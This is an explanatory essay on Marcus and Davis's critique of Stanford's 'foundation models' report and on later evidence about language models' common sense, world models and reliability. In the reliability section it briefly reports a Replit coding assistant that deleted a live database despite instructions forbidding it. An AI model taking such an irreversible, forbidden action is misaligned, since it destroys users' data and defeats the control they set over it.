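# Marcus and Davis's "Has AI Found a New Foundation?" and how its claims have held up

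## What did Marcus and Davis say about foundation models in 2021?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on broad data at large scale that developers can adapt to many tasks. The chatbots and coding assistants now in wide use run on foundation models. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in August 2021, in a 212-page report on the potential and risks of such models. A month later, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published an essay disputing the name and the expectations that came with it. They argued that the models were unreliable, that they did not understand the text they produced, and that nobody had given a good reason to think that continuing with the same approach would fix either problem.

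Marcus is a cognitive scientist. When the essay appeared, the newsletter Thoughts in Between described him as perhaps the best-known academic who thinks such models are a dead end for AI. Davis is a computer scientist at New York University, and he and Marcus had already written a book together, *Rebooting AI*. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published their essay on 11 September 2021. Stanford reprinted it on 18 October among several commentaries on the report, and two days later The Gradient published a reply by two of the report's authors.

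### The Stanford report

More than a hundred people, led by Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), and Stanford launched a Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) alongside it. The report described a two-stage method. In pretraining, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers, its parameters) learns a general task from a large amount of raw data. For a language model, the task is predicting text. In adaptation, developers fit the network to a particular job. They can train it further on examples of that job, which is called fine-tuning, or leave the parameters unchanged and put instructions and examples into the input, which is called prompting.

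Both sides of the argument used two language models as their main examples, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3. BERT, from 2018, learned by filling in words missing from sentences. GPT-3, from 2020, learned by predicting the next word. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Marcus and Davis wrote of a "database of 175 billion words" inside GPT-3, but the figure counts parameters. Making models better by increasing their size, training data and computation is known as scaling. At its larger scale, GPT-3 could take up a new task from a description in the prompt, an ability that OpenAI had not specifically trained it for and that nobody had anticipated. Bommasani and colleagues called this emergence, meaning that the behaviour arises from training without a programmer constructing it.

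Their other theme was homogenization. By 2021 almost all the leading language-processing systems were built on one of a few pretrained models, so an improvement or defect in one of those models spread to the systems built on it.

The report was cautious about foundation models. Its authors called existing ones research prototypes, wanted warning labels on any that were unfit to deploy, and admitted that they could not say whether the foundation was trustworthy. In the accompanying summary, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the models were no panacea for robustness, meaning the ability to keep working when real cases differ from the training data. Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) presented the launch as a warning from a group of academics.

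Marcus and Davis granted that the Stanford authors were "not naïve" and had discussed many weaknesses at length. But they objected to what they saw as an underlying assumption that the problems would somehow be solved. For example, the Stanford report forecast uses in surgery and law without explaining how anyone would achieve them.

### The argument

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis started from the ordinary meaning of "foundation." People who write a web browser or a video game build on hardware and an operating system that let them store and retrieve files with essentially perfect reliability. Without that reliability, they could not build the browser. Marcus and Davis argued that a foundation for AI should offer something comparable. It should absorb new information, and dependably use that information and reason from one point to another. It should also extract the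 meaning of a text and judge whether the text is valid.

The standard here is reliability, meaning how often a system is right across the full range of cases it will meet and across repeated runs of the same case. A striking demonstration shows only that a system can succeed once. Bommasani and colleagues had also drawn the operating-system comparison, in their discussion of security. They pointed out that a layer supporting many applications is a prime target for attackers and a place where defenders can concentrate their effort. Marcus and Davis used the comparison to ask whether the layer worked well enough to build on.

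They then listed seven elements that they considered indispensable to general intelligence:

1. A cognitive model (many researchers say "world model"): an internal record of what exists, how things relate and how they change, which the system can consult and update. A household robot has to keep track of what is in the house. A system reading a story has to follow where the characters are now and what has happened to them so far.
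2. A great deal of real-world knowledge in reusable form. From the fact that most people in Warsaw speak Polish, a system should be able to infer that Lech from Warsaw probably does, and that someone planning to visit him might want to learn a little.
3. The ability to reason about relationships between things as well as to identify them. Watching a person mix two juices and drink them, a system should grasp that the juices are now one drink and that the person is no longer thirsty.
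4. Compositionality, the way the meaning of a whole is built from its parts and how they are combined. Anyone who hears of a woman who went up a mountain and came down with a diamond can work out that she probably has a diamond now.
5. Common sense that goes beyond isolated facts, resting on a basic grasp of time, space and causality and on categories such as physical objects, mental states and dealings between people.
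6. The ability to reason about what it knows. If a mixture of juices is not toxic, drinking it is unlikely to kill anyone.
7. The capacity to represent and reason about human values. A chatbot that gives medical advice should not recommend suicide.

The items overlap (especially the second, fifth and sixth), and Marcus and Davis offered no test for whether a system has one of them. They also didn't specify how a system must acquire them. The list doesn't require engineers to build a cognitive model by hand, for example, so a network that learned one through training would seem to qualify.

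Marcus and Davis then argued that pretrained models "largely try to shortcut" all of this. They cited a few failures as evidence. GPT-3 gave a story about mixed juices a fatal ending, BERT ignored the word "not", and an image model mistook an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" for an iPod. Their own trials of GPT-3 were brief because OpenAI had for over a year refused them what they regarded as proper scientific access. They concluded from these shortcuts that systems built on such models would inevitably be untrustworthy. In their view, large pretrained models could do almost anything well enough for a proof of concept, but "precious little" reliably.

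The weakest step in Marcus and Davis's argument is the one from the failures to the missing elements. A foolish answer shows that a model got that question wrong, but not whether the underlying ability is absent, patchy, or likely to appear in a larger model trained the same way. Bommasani and colleagues had considered similar failures. In their chapter on the philosophy of understanding, they wrote that the best models "invariably lapse" into a kind of incoherence that suggests mere mimicry, and then asked whether the lapses were inherent. They tentatively concluded that scepticism about future models might be premature, especially for models trained on images and other data along with text. The two groups therefore largely agreed about what GPT-3 was like but disagreed about what its mistakes implied for its successors.

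The step to untrustworthiness is also partly independent of the one before it. People make errors despite having all seven elements, and a calculator is reliable without most of them. A model could in principle come to understand fruit juice perfectly well and still be too unreliable to trust with a patient.

### Five concerns about the report

Marcus and Davis closed with five complaints about the report itself. The first was that calling pretrained language models "foundation" models was misleading, and odd in a report whose authors admitted to not understanding the quality of the foundation. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also criticized the branding, calling it a brilliant "PR stunt" that presupposed the models' place in any future AI. Davis told Tech Monitor that the models were "not foundational for AI, or anything else". At the workshop that Stanford CRFM (2021) opened on 23 August, the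 Berkeley computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik described them as "castles in the air".

Malik was milder in writing. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) said he liked the core idea of pretraining a big general model and then fine-tuning it, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014. He called the castles "quite useful" but said they lacked grounding, a connection between words and the experience of seeing, moving and acting in a physical world. He was attacking the claim that language models offer a template for all AI research, and he allowed that this was perhaps a stronger claim than the Stanford authors had intended.

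The second complaint was "magical thinking". Marcus and Davis picked out sentences that promised results without a mechanism, including one about models offering "new leverage for controlling the combinatorial explosion inherent to search". (In a search problem such as proving a theorem, the possible sequences of steps multiply until no computer can try them all.) That sentence, from the report's overview, is vague, but the corresponding chapter is more concrete. In it, the Stanford authors proposed that a model trained on many proofs should generate promising next steps, while a simulated environment reports what remains to be proved. They worked through a geometry problem in which a diagram could suggest which line to draw, and conceded that training data pairing diagrams with formal reasoning was scarce. At least in this case, the complaint fits the overview better than the chapter.

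Third, they criticized the report for a "not-invented-here" attitude to earlier work in linguistics, psychology, software engineering and machine learning. For instance, they thought a passage on balancing compositional rules against exceptions (red wine is not red in the way a red onion is) awkwardly recast what Steven Pinker had written in *Words and Rules* in 1999. Two of their charges are factual and can be checked against the first version of the report, dated 16 August 2021.

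One is that the report never mentions overfitting, which Marcus and Davis defined as memorizing superficial patterns in the data instead of learning the underlying generalities. This can be true at most of the word. The robustness chapter has a passage on "spurious correlations", in which a model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in training, such as the grass behind a cow, and the authors warned there that larger models would not simply fix the problem. The theory chapter contains a formula for the error, or loss, of an adapted model:

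*loss on the task ≤ lowest loss that adaptation could reach + generalization error*

Generalization error reflects the gap between a model's performance on its training sample and its performance on the whole population of cases, which overfitting widens. The authors left this term largely to existing theory and concentrated on the other term, because they thought the new puzzle was why pretraining on one kind of data should help with a different task. A reader could fault them for passing over generalization error quickly.

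Marcus and Davis's other charge is that there is "not a word" about a list of established techniques that includes graphical models and probabilistic methods. They are wrong about probabilistic methods. The theory chapter discusses probabilistic derivations for latent variable models, which explain observed data through hidden variables and which researchers often draw as graphical models. But the discussion is short and treats these models as a way to analyse pretrained networks, whereas Marcus and Davis wanted older techniques considered as ingredients. Elsewhere the Stanford authors went some way towards this. They discussed networks that retrieve facts from knowledge graphs (databases of entities and the links between them), credited compositionality to "classic ideas from symbolic AI", and recommended building known structure, such as geographic coordinates, into training. Marcus and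 Davis were therefore also wrong to say that the report contained no discussion of how existing knowledge of a domain might help.

Marcus and Davis's fourth concern was that foundation models had had only a modest effect on practical AI outside a few language applications such as translation and web search. They wrote that the famous successes at quiz shows, Go and poker came from specialized systems, and that a foundation model had no natural way to convert rupees into kroner. This was a reasonable description of 2021. The report's own leading examples of deployment were Google's search engine, which used BERT as one signal among others, and the newly launched coding assistant Copilot.

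Marcus and Davis's final concern was the effect on research. They shared the linguist Emily Bender's worry that exaggerated claims for these models "suck the oxygen out of the room" for everything else. They did not object to individuals who liked the approach, but they thought that when Stanford backed it so heavily without seriously considering alternatives, the whole field would take that as a signal to do the same. Malik, drawing on forty years' experience, argued similarly that researchers over-invest in the current paradigm and miss the big idea developing in a neglected area. He thought it sensible for Google or Microsoft to spend heavily on language models, but wanted universities to support a wider range of approaches.

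Steinhardt (2021) made a different criticism in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a commentary that Stanford published on the same day as Malik's. He thought the report had identified the right themes, emergence and homogenization, but had not followed them to their conclusions. In his view, it had underrated how quickly such systems could change.

### Stanford's reply

In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang spent much of their answer on the name. They had rejected existing terms ("language model" was too narrow, since the class included models of images, proteins and code) and then run a tournament among new candidates, including "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model". They chose "foundation" for the function it describes, since builders lay a foundation first and it is useless until they put something on top. They avoided "foundational"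 because it would suggest that the models supply the basic principles of AI. They added that foundations can also be shaky, and that the existing ones were shaky "in significant ways".

That last admission gives Marcus and Davis much of what they wanted. Bommasani and Liang used "foundation" to mean something that other things are built on, while their critics took it as a claim that the models were sound. The Stanford report was partly responsible for the confusion, since it also said that the word was meant to convey gravity and that well-made foundations are "reliable bedrock".

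On grounding, Bommasani and Liang quoted and agreed with Malik's list of what AI needs. They denied that foundation models had to be text-only. CLIP had learned from pairs of images and captions, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT joined a pretrained language model to a separate neural model of how physical objects behave. They also expected foundation models to be combined with methods that impose structure from the top down, such as causal networks, probabilistic programs and formal systems. They suggested that a foundation model might supply fast, intuitive judgement and other methods slow, deliberate judgement, a distinction borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

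They also wrote that a foundation model is "only one component" of an AI system. The same words appear in the August version of the report, so this was not a concession to critics. In that version, they explained that a deployed system might need many different modules, custom rules and checks of the model's answers against relevant documents.

Bommasani and Liang's response on research priorities was less substantial. They argued that drawing attention to these models need not displace other work, and that members of the center were themselves pursuing research unrelated or even contrary to foundation models. That was no doubt true, but Marcus and Davis were concerned about how a prestigious endorsement would affect other researchers' incentives. The report itself had noted how much language research already depended on BERT, "a particular (and somewhat arbitrary) foundation model". Bommasani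 and Liang did not address the seven elements or the demand for operating-system reliability.

The term "foundation model" stayed in use after the dispute, though lawmakers have not used it consistently. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set reporting requirements for developers of certain "dual-use foundation models", with a definition close to Stanford's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Parliament used "foundation model" in its 2023 version of the European Union's AI Act, but the final 2024 law uses "general-purpose AI model". The Stanford authors had considered and rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that the models were unfinished.

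### What Marcus and Davis predicted, and what they only doubted

Marcus and Davis expected large pretrained models to "figure prominently" in AI for the near future and to play an important commercial role for some time to come, and they thought the work worth pursuing. Despite the essay's confident tone, they did not forecast that language models would fail. Their only unhedged negative prediction was that untrustworthy systems would be the "inevitable result" of skipping the seven elements.

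Most of Marcus and Davis's other claims are doubts. They saw "no good reason, beyond mere hope" to think that foundation models could supply a real foundation, and thought it unwise to assume that the techniques would suffice for AI in general. These doubts were judgements about the evidence available in 2021, so a later model's success does not make them false. But later evidence can supersede them, and each success that Marcus and Davis gave no reason to expect counts against their judgement.

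Marcus and Davis qualified two of their claims in ways that matter for judging them later. They said foundation models were more like parlor tricks than genuine intelligence "at least in their current incarnations", so this claim covers only GPT-3 and its contemporaries. They also saw no reason to think that foundation models could even in principle match the specialized game-playing systems, but they added "(on their own)". They did not say what would count as help, which might include a calculator called by the model, a search procedure wrapped around it, or further training after pretraining. Since the Stanford authors had always described the model as one part of a larger system, either side could claim credit if such a combination succeeded.

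Later models provide a test of much of this. If GPT-3 and BERT failed because they lacked an understanding that pretraining cannot supply, then larger models built along the same lines should keep making similar errors, at least on reworded versions of the original examples. If shortcuts make systems untrustworthy, the models should keep failing when people use them for consequential work, even as average scores rise. And if pretrained networks cannot manage games, arithmetic or databases on their own, any progress they have made on these tasks should come from something that engineers added.

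## Do later models understand what GPT-3 got wrong?

Newer models no longer make the particular mistakes that Marcus and Davis cited, and both critics said so in January 2025. It is harder to tell whether the models now understand juice or have only stopped failing on well-known questions about it, as the history of the juice example shows.

### Rerunning the juice example

The example is one of 157 tests that Douglas Summers-Stay ran for Marcus and Davis in August 2020, each an opening for GPT-3 to continue. In this one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."

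*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives all the results, including those for a version with bleach. When GPT-3 was set to return the text it rated most probable, the bleach drinker went to hospital and the grape juice drinker died. At a more random setting, the bleach drinker took a big gulp and thought it tasted OK. The opening reads like the start of a poisoning story, which partly explains why a model trained to continue text would give it a grim ending. But a system that understood what the liquids were would have treated bleach as the more dangerous one, so the two results together are better evidence of a weakness than the grape juice result alone.

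Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded the prompts it handled sensibly and kept no record of them. The tests therefore show that GPT-3 could fail in these ways, but not how often it failed on ordinary text.

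In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave a newer version six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed. He judged four of the answers right, one questionable and one wrong. This time the thirsty narrator took a sip "to see if grape juice ruins the taste of cranberry juice".

Alexander also pointed out that some of the old failures were reasonable continuations. For instance, Marcus had wanted "English" after "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", but the model wrote "Spanish". Americans rarely say they are fluent in English, so someone who wrote that sentence may well have meant Spanish. When Alexander reworded the prompt to be about a Trenton native's most likely first language, the model wrote "English".

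Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 of their examples on the newer version. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. They objected that Alexander had retested only past failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. They found some deterioration. When six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that there are seven, but the newer version answered five.

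That objection is sound, but Davis and Marcus marked the answers severely. The newer model wrote that the mixed juices were "not going to taste great" but would "probably be fine", and they marked this as flawed because a little grape juice would hardly spoil the taste. They failed a sensible answer about a restaurant that forgot the soup spoon because it added that you could ask for a fork. They had also counted any reasonable continuation as a success in 2020, whereas in 2022 a significant fault of style was enough to make an answer flawed. The marking may have hidden some real improvement, though they did acknowledge that the bizarre answers had become much rarer and the errors subtler.

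After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's post tried all 15 of its prompts on the new model. These were the six GPT-3 prompts and nine older ones that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-4 got every one right. The reader had first asked for short answers, which made it clearer that the task was not to tell a story.

This result has the same selection problem as Alexander's. It may also reflect contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. The prompts had been public for more than two years, and Marcus and Davis had published many of them with comments explaining the right answer. Another user reworded a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is evidence against simple memorization, though from very few examples.

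### What Alexander and Marcus disagreed about

Alexander saw a cycle in which a company releases a model, and Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. Within a year or two a bigger model does those tasks, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones. Alexander thought the failures Marcus chose were poor evidence because scaling kept removing them, though he didn't think this proved Marcus wrong about intelligence in general.

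In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up. But he cared more about whether the general kinds of failure persisted, and he saw no reason to think the models had acquired a cognitive model of the world. OpenAI kept its training data secret and might even have added his examples to it. New failures were also easy to find. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again, and the answer was nine months, the time it takes for a new cow to be born.

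Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same architecture with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many.

The bet could not have settled much, because two experts could collect many obvious mistakes in a day from a system that was wrong only 1% of the time. To distinguish between the two views, someone would have to measure whether the error rate kept falling on questions not chosen for their difficulty. Alexander asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, a later model should not reach 100%. Marcus had not named a type of problem that later models would still be unable to solve.

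Alexander also doubted that silly mistakes reveal a missing faculty. He asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and she scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, yet nobody would conclude that she had no model of the world. One child is too small a sample to prove much, and she may have erred for different reasons than GPT-3 did. Still, the comparison shows that Marcus needed much more than the errors themselves to establish their cause. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

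In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, Davis and Marcus conceded in January 2025 that recent models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but they listed new ones. In Davis's experiments, an OpenAI model described an astronaut on the far side of the moon seeing the Earth, and it confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. They wrote that any one example could be fixed, but more kept appearing because nobody had a robust solution. Exposing these errors took harder questions than the one about juice, which is a sign of progress, though Davis and Marcus did not treat it as one.

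The argument resumed over images in 2025, when Alexander won a bet with one of his readers. He had bet that image generators would soon manage a set of prompts they had failed in 2022. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the models had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed all four times, for example by giving the bear two heads. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

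Marcus's pictures show errors in drawing, whereas the apple labelled "iPod" was an error in recognition, in which the model went by the written word instead of the fruit. Both tasks require relating the parts of a scene correctly. But a model could learn to tell a label from the object it is attached to and still draw a bear with the wrong number of heads, so the pictures don't show that later models still make the recognition error.

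### Newer tests of common sense

Several researchers have since tried to measure these weaknesses with questions that the models are less likely to have seen. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, wrote 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a tempting wrong answer. In one, you need to return a rental car to an agency across the street and must decide whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right 80.3% of the time. It was right on every run for only 74% of the questions, so some of its successes were partly luck. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results table reports 300 answers per model, which is only three runs per question.

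Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test any people. That matters most for the three questions that every model got wrong on every run. The models may share a weakness, or the official answers may be debatable. The trend across models is clearer, with scores rising from 39.7% for GPT-4o (2024) to 70.7% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

BrainBench also has a category for negation, the weakness that the linguist Allyson Ettinger had found in BERT. Asked to complete "A robin is not a ___", BERT ranked "bird" among its top choices, just as it did without the "not". Tang's questions are harder, with nested negations and exceptions, and the eight models averaged 60.8%. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 47%, while the older, smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 73%. But each model answered only five questions three times, so those scores are 7 and 11 right answers out of 15. The models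 still make mistakes on complicated negation, but the sample is too small to show which ones handle it best.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger and harder test. Each of its 1,145 questions asks for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and refused to go along with the plan only 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues had kept questions that a strong model failed and rewritten those it passed, so, as they acknowledge, the score is weak evidence about everyday use.

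They argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it. For four of the models, they took the cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the misleading story. More than 90% of the answers were correct. This is good evidence about those cases, but it leaves out the answers in which the model never noticed the problem, which made up 31% of all answers even for Claude Opus 4.7. A general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible also raised scores substantially, so at least some of those failures were avoidable too.

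Another approach is to keep one easy problem and change only the details. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, which gave the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. GPT-4 was right nearly every time with some numbers and almost never with others. It had no such trouble with control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there were in total. GPT-4 could evidently do each step but did not reliably recognize the same problem when the numbers changed.

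Nezhurina and colleagues also tested the effect of contamination by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the Alice problem. Its accuracy on that problem rose from about zero to nearly perfect, but it still did badly on a closely related problem about Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern although they hadn't trained it, and they suspect that the published problem had leaked into its training data. But Anthropic released that model only a month after the problem appeared, which left little time for a leak. The experiment shows that contamination can produce a misleading score, but not whether it did so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

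Their newest models date from 2025. Several were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek-R1's scores still varied widely between versions of a similar problem about friends, but those of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only a little and were above 70%. The newest models in the car wash study came out in April 2026. Scores have risen quickly between generations, so all these figures probably understate what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

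People make mistakes on such questions too, and critics have sometimes overestimated human performance. Vittoria Dentella, Marcus and three colleagues reported in 2024 that language models did worse than people at understanding simple statements about things like who had kissed whom. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same questions to 120 people. Those who could look back at the statement got 85.2% right, and those who could not got 73%. GPT-4 got 81%, and a newer reasoning model in OpenAI's o1 series answered every question correctly.

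Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, but it is a less fair comparison, because a language model can draw on every word of the statement while it answers. When people could reread the statement, GPT-4 did slightly worse than they did. The newer model beat people whether or not they could reread it, so the gap that Marcus and his co-authors reported has gone on this test.

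### Looking for a cognitive model inside the network

Scores alone cannot show how a network reaches its answers, and in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) they were especially misleading. The paper tested eight models on 80 yes-or-no questions about worlds where the evidence contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. It also trained a simple program, called a probe, to read information from each network's internal activity. The models answered correctly between 35% and 52.5% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, but the probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time for every model.

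A wrong answer is weak evidence that a network lacks the relevant information. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers change the network's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves from written lists of moves, without showing it a board. Probes could reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered this internal board without changing the list of moves, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the network computes and uses a stand-in for the board. If so, training on prediction alone produced at least part of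 what Marcus and Davis meant by a cognitive model.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked for more. If a network has learned how a domain works, they reasoned, it should draw on that when it learns a new task in the same domain. They trained a small network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

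*F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²*

The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))*, which leaves out distance. The task was somewhat unfair, since light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path around a sun. The orbits contained little information about a planet's mass, but that doesn't explain why the network also got distance wrong.

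They found something similar in Othello. A network that relied on the board would treat two games alike on new tasks that depended only on the board if the games had reached the same position, and differently if they had not. A transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3, did no better on either measure after training on 20 million games than without it. In a related experiment, a network trained to reconstruct the board often got the pieces wrong but kept enough of the board to get the set of legal moves right.

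The two Othello results are compatible. A network can use an internal board to choose moves without being able to use it for other tasks. Marcus and Davis wanted knowledge in reusable form, so Vafa and colleagues' result supports them on that point. However, these small networks were trained only on orbits or Othello moves, and a model trained on a large part of the internet might reuse its knowledge better.

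Research on language models gives a mixed picture. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how language models handle stories in which two characters change the state of objects, sometimes without the other noticing. They found a mechanism that links each character to an object and its state, and retrieves the right state when the model is asked about it. It can keep what a character believes separate from what is true. This looks like a modest cognitive model that nobody programmed in.

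In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three language models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions that put objects in, took them out or moved them. If a model kept a running record of where everything was, a probe should have been able to read it from the model's internal state. The probe succeeded less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text. A probe for the contents of just the box being asked about was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models apparently gathered the relevant facts only when they reached the question.

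This shortcut often works, but it can cause errors. To handle an object's removal, the models attached a tag that suppressed the object's name in general, instead of recording that it had left a particular box. From this the researchers predicted errors that existing tests had missed, and the models made them. Marcus and Davis had argued that such shortcuts cause foolish mistakes, and this is a documented example. But the researchers had the models complete each sentence immediately, without letting them write out intermediate steps. A reasoning model can list the contents of every box as it goes along, which gives it a written version of the record that these models did not keep internally.

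## Have the models become reliable enough to trust?

A model could track seven boxes perfectly and still make too many mistakes to run a warehouse. Marcus and Davis's central claim in their 2021 essay was that large pretrained models could do very little reliably. Whether that is still true depends on the task and how many times in a row the model has to get it right.

### Long tasks and small errors

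Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and an error at one step makes errors elsewhere neither more nor less likely. Then:

*chance that every step succeeds = pⁿ*

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. The two systems' scores on single questions would differ by less than one percentage point, but only the second would usually complete the long task.

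The formula assumes that nobody notices a mistake. Suppose instead that a check catches nine errors in ten, and the system retries each step until the check passes. At 99% accuracy per attempt, this cuts the error rate from one step in a hundred to about one in a thousand, and raises the chance of a run without errors from 37% to about 90%. Such checks are one reason progress has been fast in programming, where a model can run its code and see whether it works.

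Retrying only helps if the second attempt avoids the first one's mistake and the mistake can be undone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A check that ran after the deletion would have come too late.

### The same task, five times

Average accuracy can also hide how a system fails. Imagine one system that solves 90% of its tasks every time and never solves the rest, and another that solves every task nine times out of ten. Both score 90%. But if each gets five attempts at every task, the first will succeed on all five for 90% of the tasks, and the second for only 59%. Users can learn which tasks the first system fails and avoid them, while the second might fail at any task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this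 measure, the chance that several attempts at a task all succeed, and calls it "repeated-run success".

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the models as agents, which could use software tools and take a series of actions to complete a task. The tasks were 26 customer service requests, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and 165 assignments that were more open-ended and involved browsing the web and working with files. Each agent attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely on the open-ended tasks.

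That sounds like strong support for Marcus and Davis, but it depends on what Rabanser and colleagues meant by reliability. They wanted a measure that was independent of accuracy. One component, for example, is:

*outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²*

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. But zero out of five also scores 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. An agent that always fails half its tasks and always succeeds at the other half therefore scores the same as one that always succeeds at all of them. The flat trend means that new agents remain unpredictable on tasks they can sometimes do, though they may fail less often than old ones. That unpredictability is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised.

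Some other results were more encouraging. The agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, and the newest ones broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The models' stated confidence had also come closer to their actual success rates. On the open-ended tasks, however, they had not become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Many were also sensitive to rewording, so asking to "end my plan" could have a different result from asking to "cancel my subscription".

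Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person reviews an assistant's work before it takes effect. Marcus and Davis's comparison with an operating system leaves out this kind of supervised use. Nobody reviews each file that a computer saves, but people have always reviewed the work of junior colleagues, and coding assistants became popular with the same kind of review.

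### Physics problems and freelance projects

The best evidence against "precious little" comes from work with a definite answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and would take a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without web search it got 46.

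Chandra and colleagues had first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists who had supplied the problems, the errors turned out to be in the specialists' own solutions. On this set, GPT-6 Astra made fewer mistakes than the original answer key. The one problem it missed, which every other model also missed, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and involved some wordplay.

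Each agent took the test only once, so the result is weak evidence of consistency. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time would still get at least 49 out of 50 about once in every eight attempts. A physicist who needs a single calculation may not mind whether the true figure is 93% or 99%, but the difference matters a great deal when dozens of calculations depend on one another. Errors in linked problems are not always independent. GLM 5.3, one of the weaker models, made a sign error early in a group of linked problems and carried it through the rest. At the same overall accuracy, mistakes that cluster this way leave more runs free of errors, but a single mistake can spoil a whole project.

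Chandra and colleagues deliberately asked for problems that known methods could solve. They say that agents are worse at choosing an interesting question, or at switching to an easier and equally interesting one when the original proves too hard. They base this on their experience and conversations, and didn't measure it.

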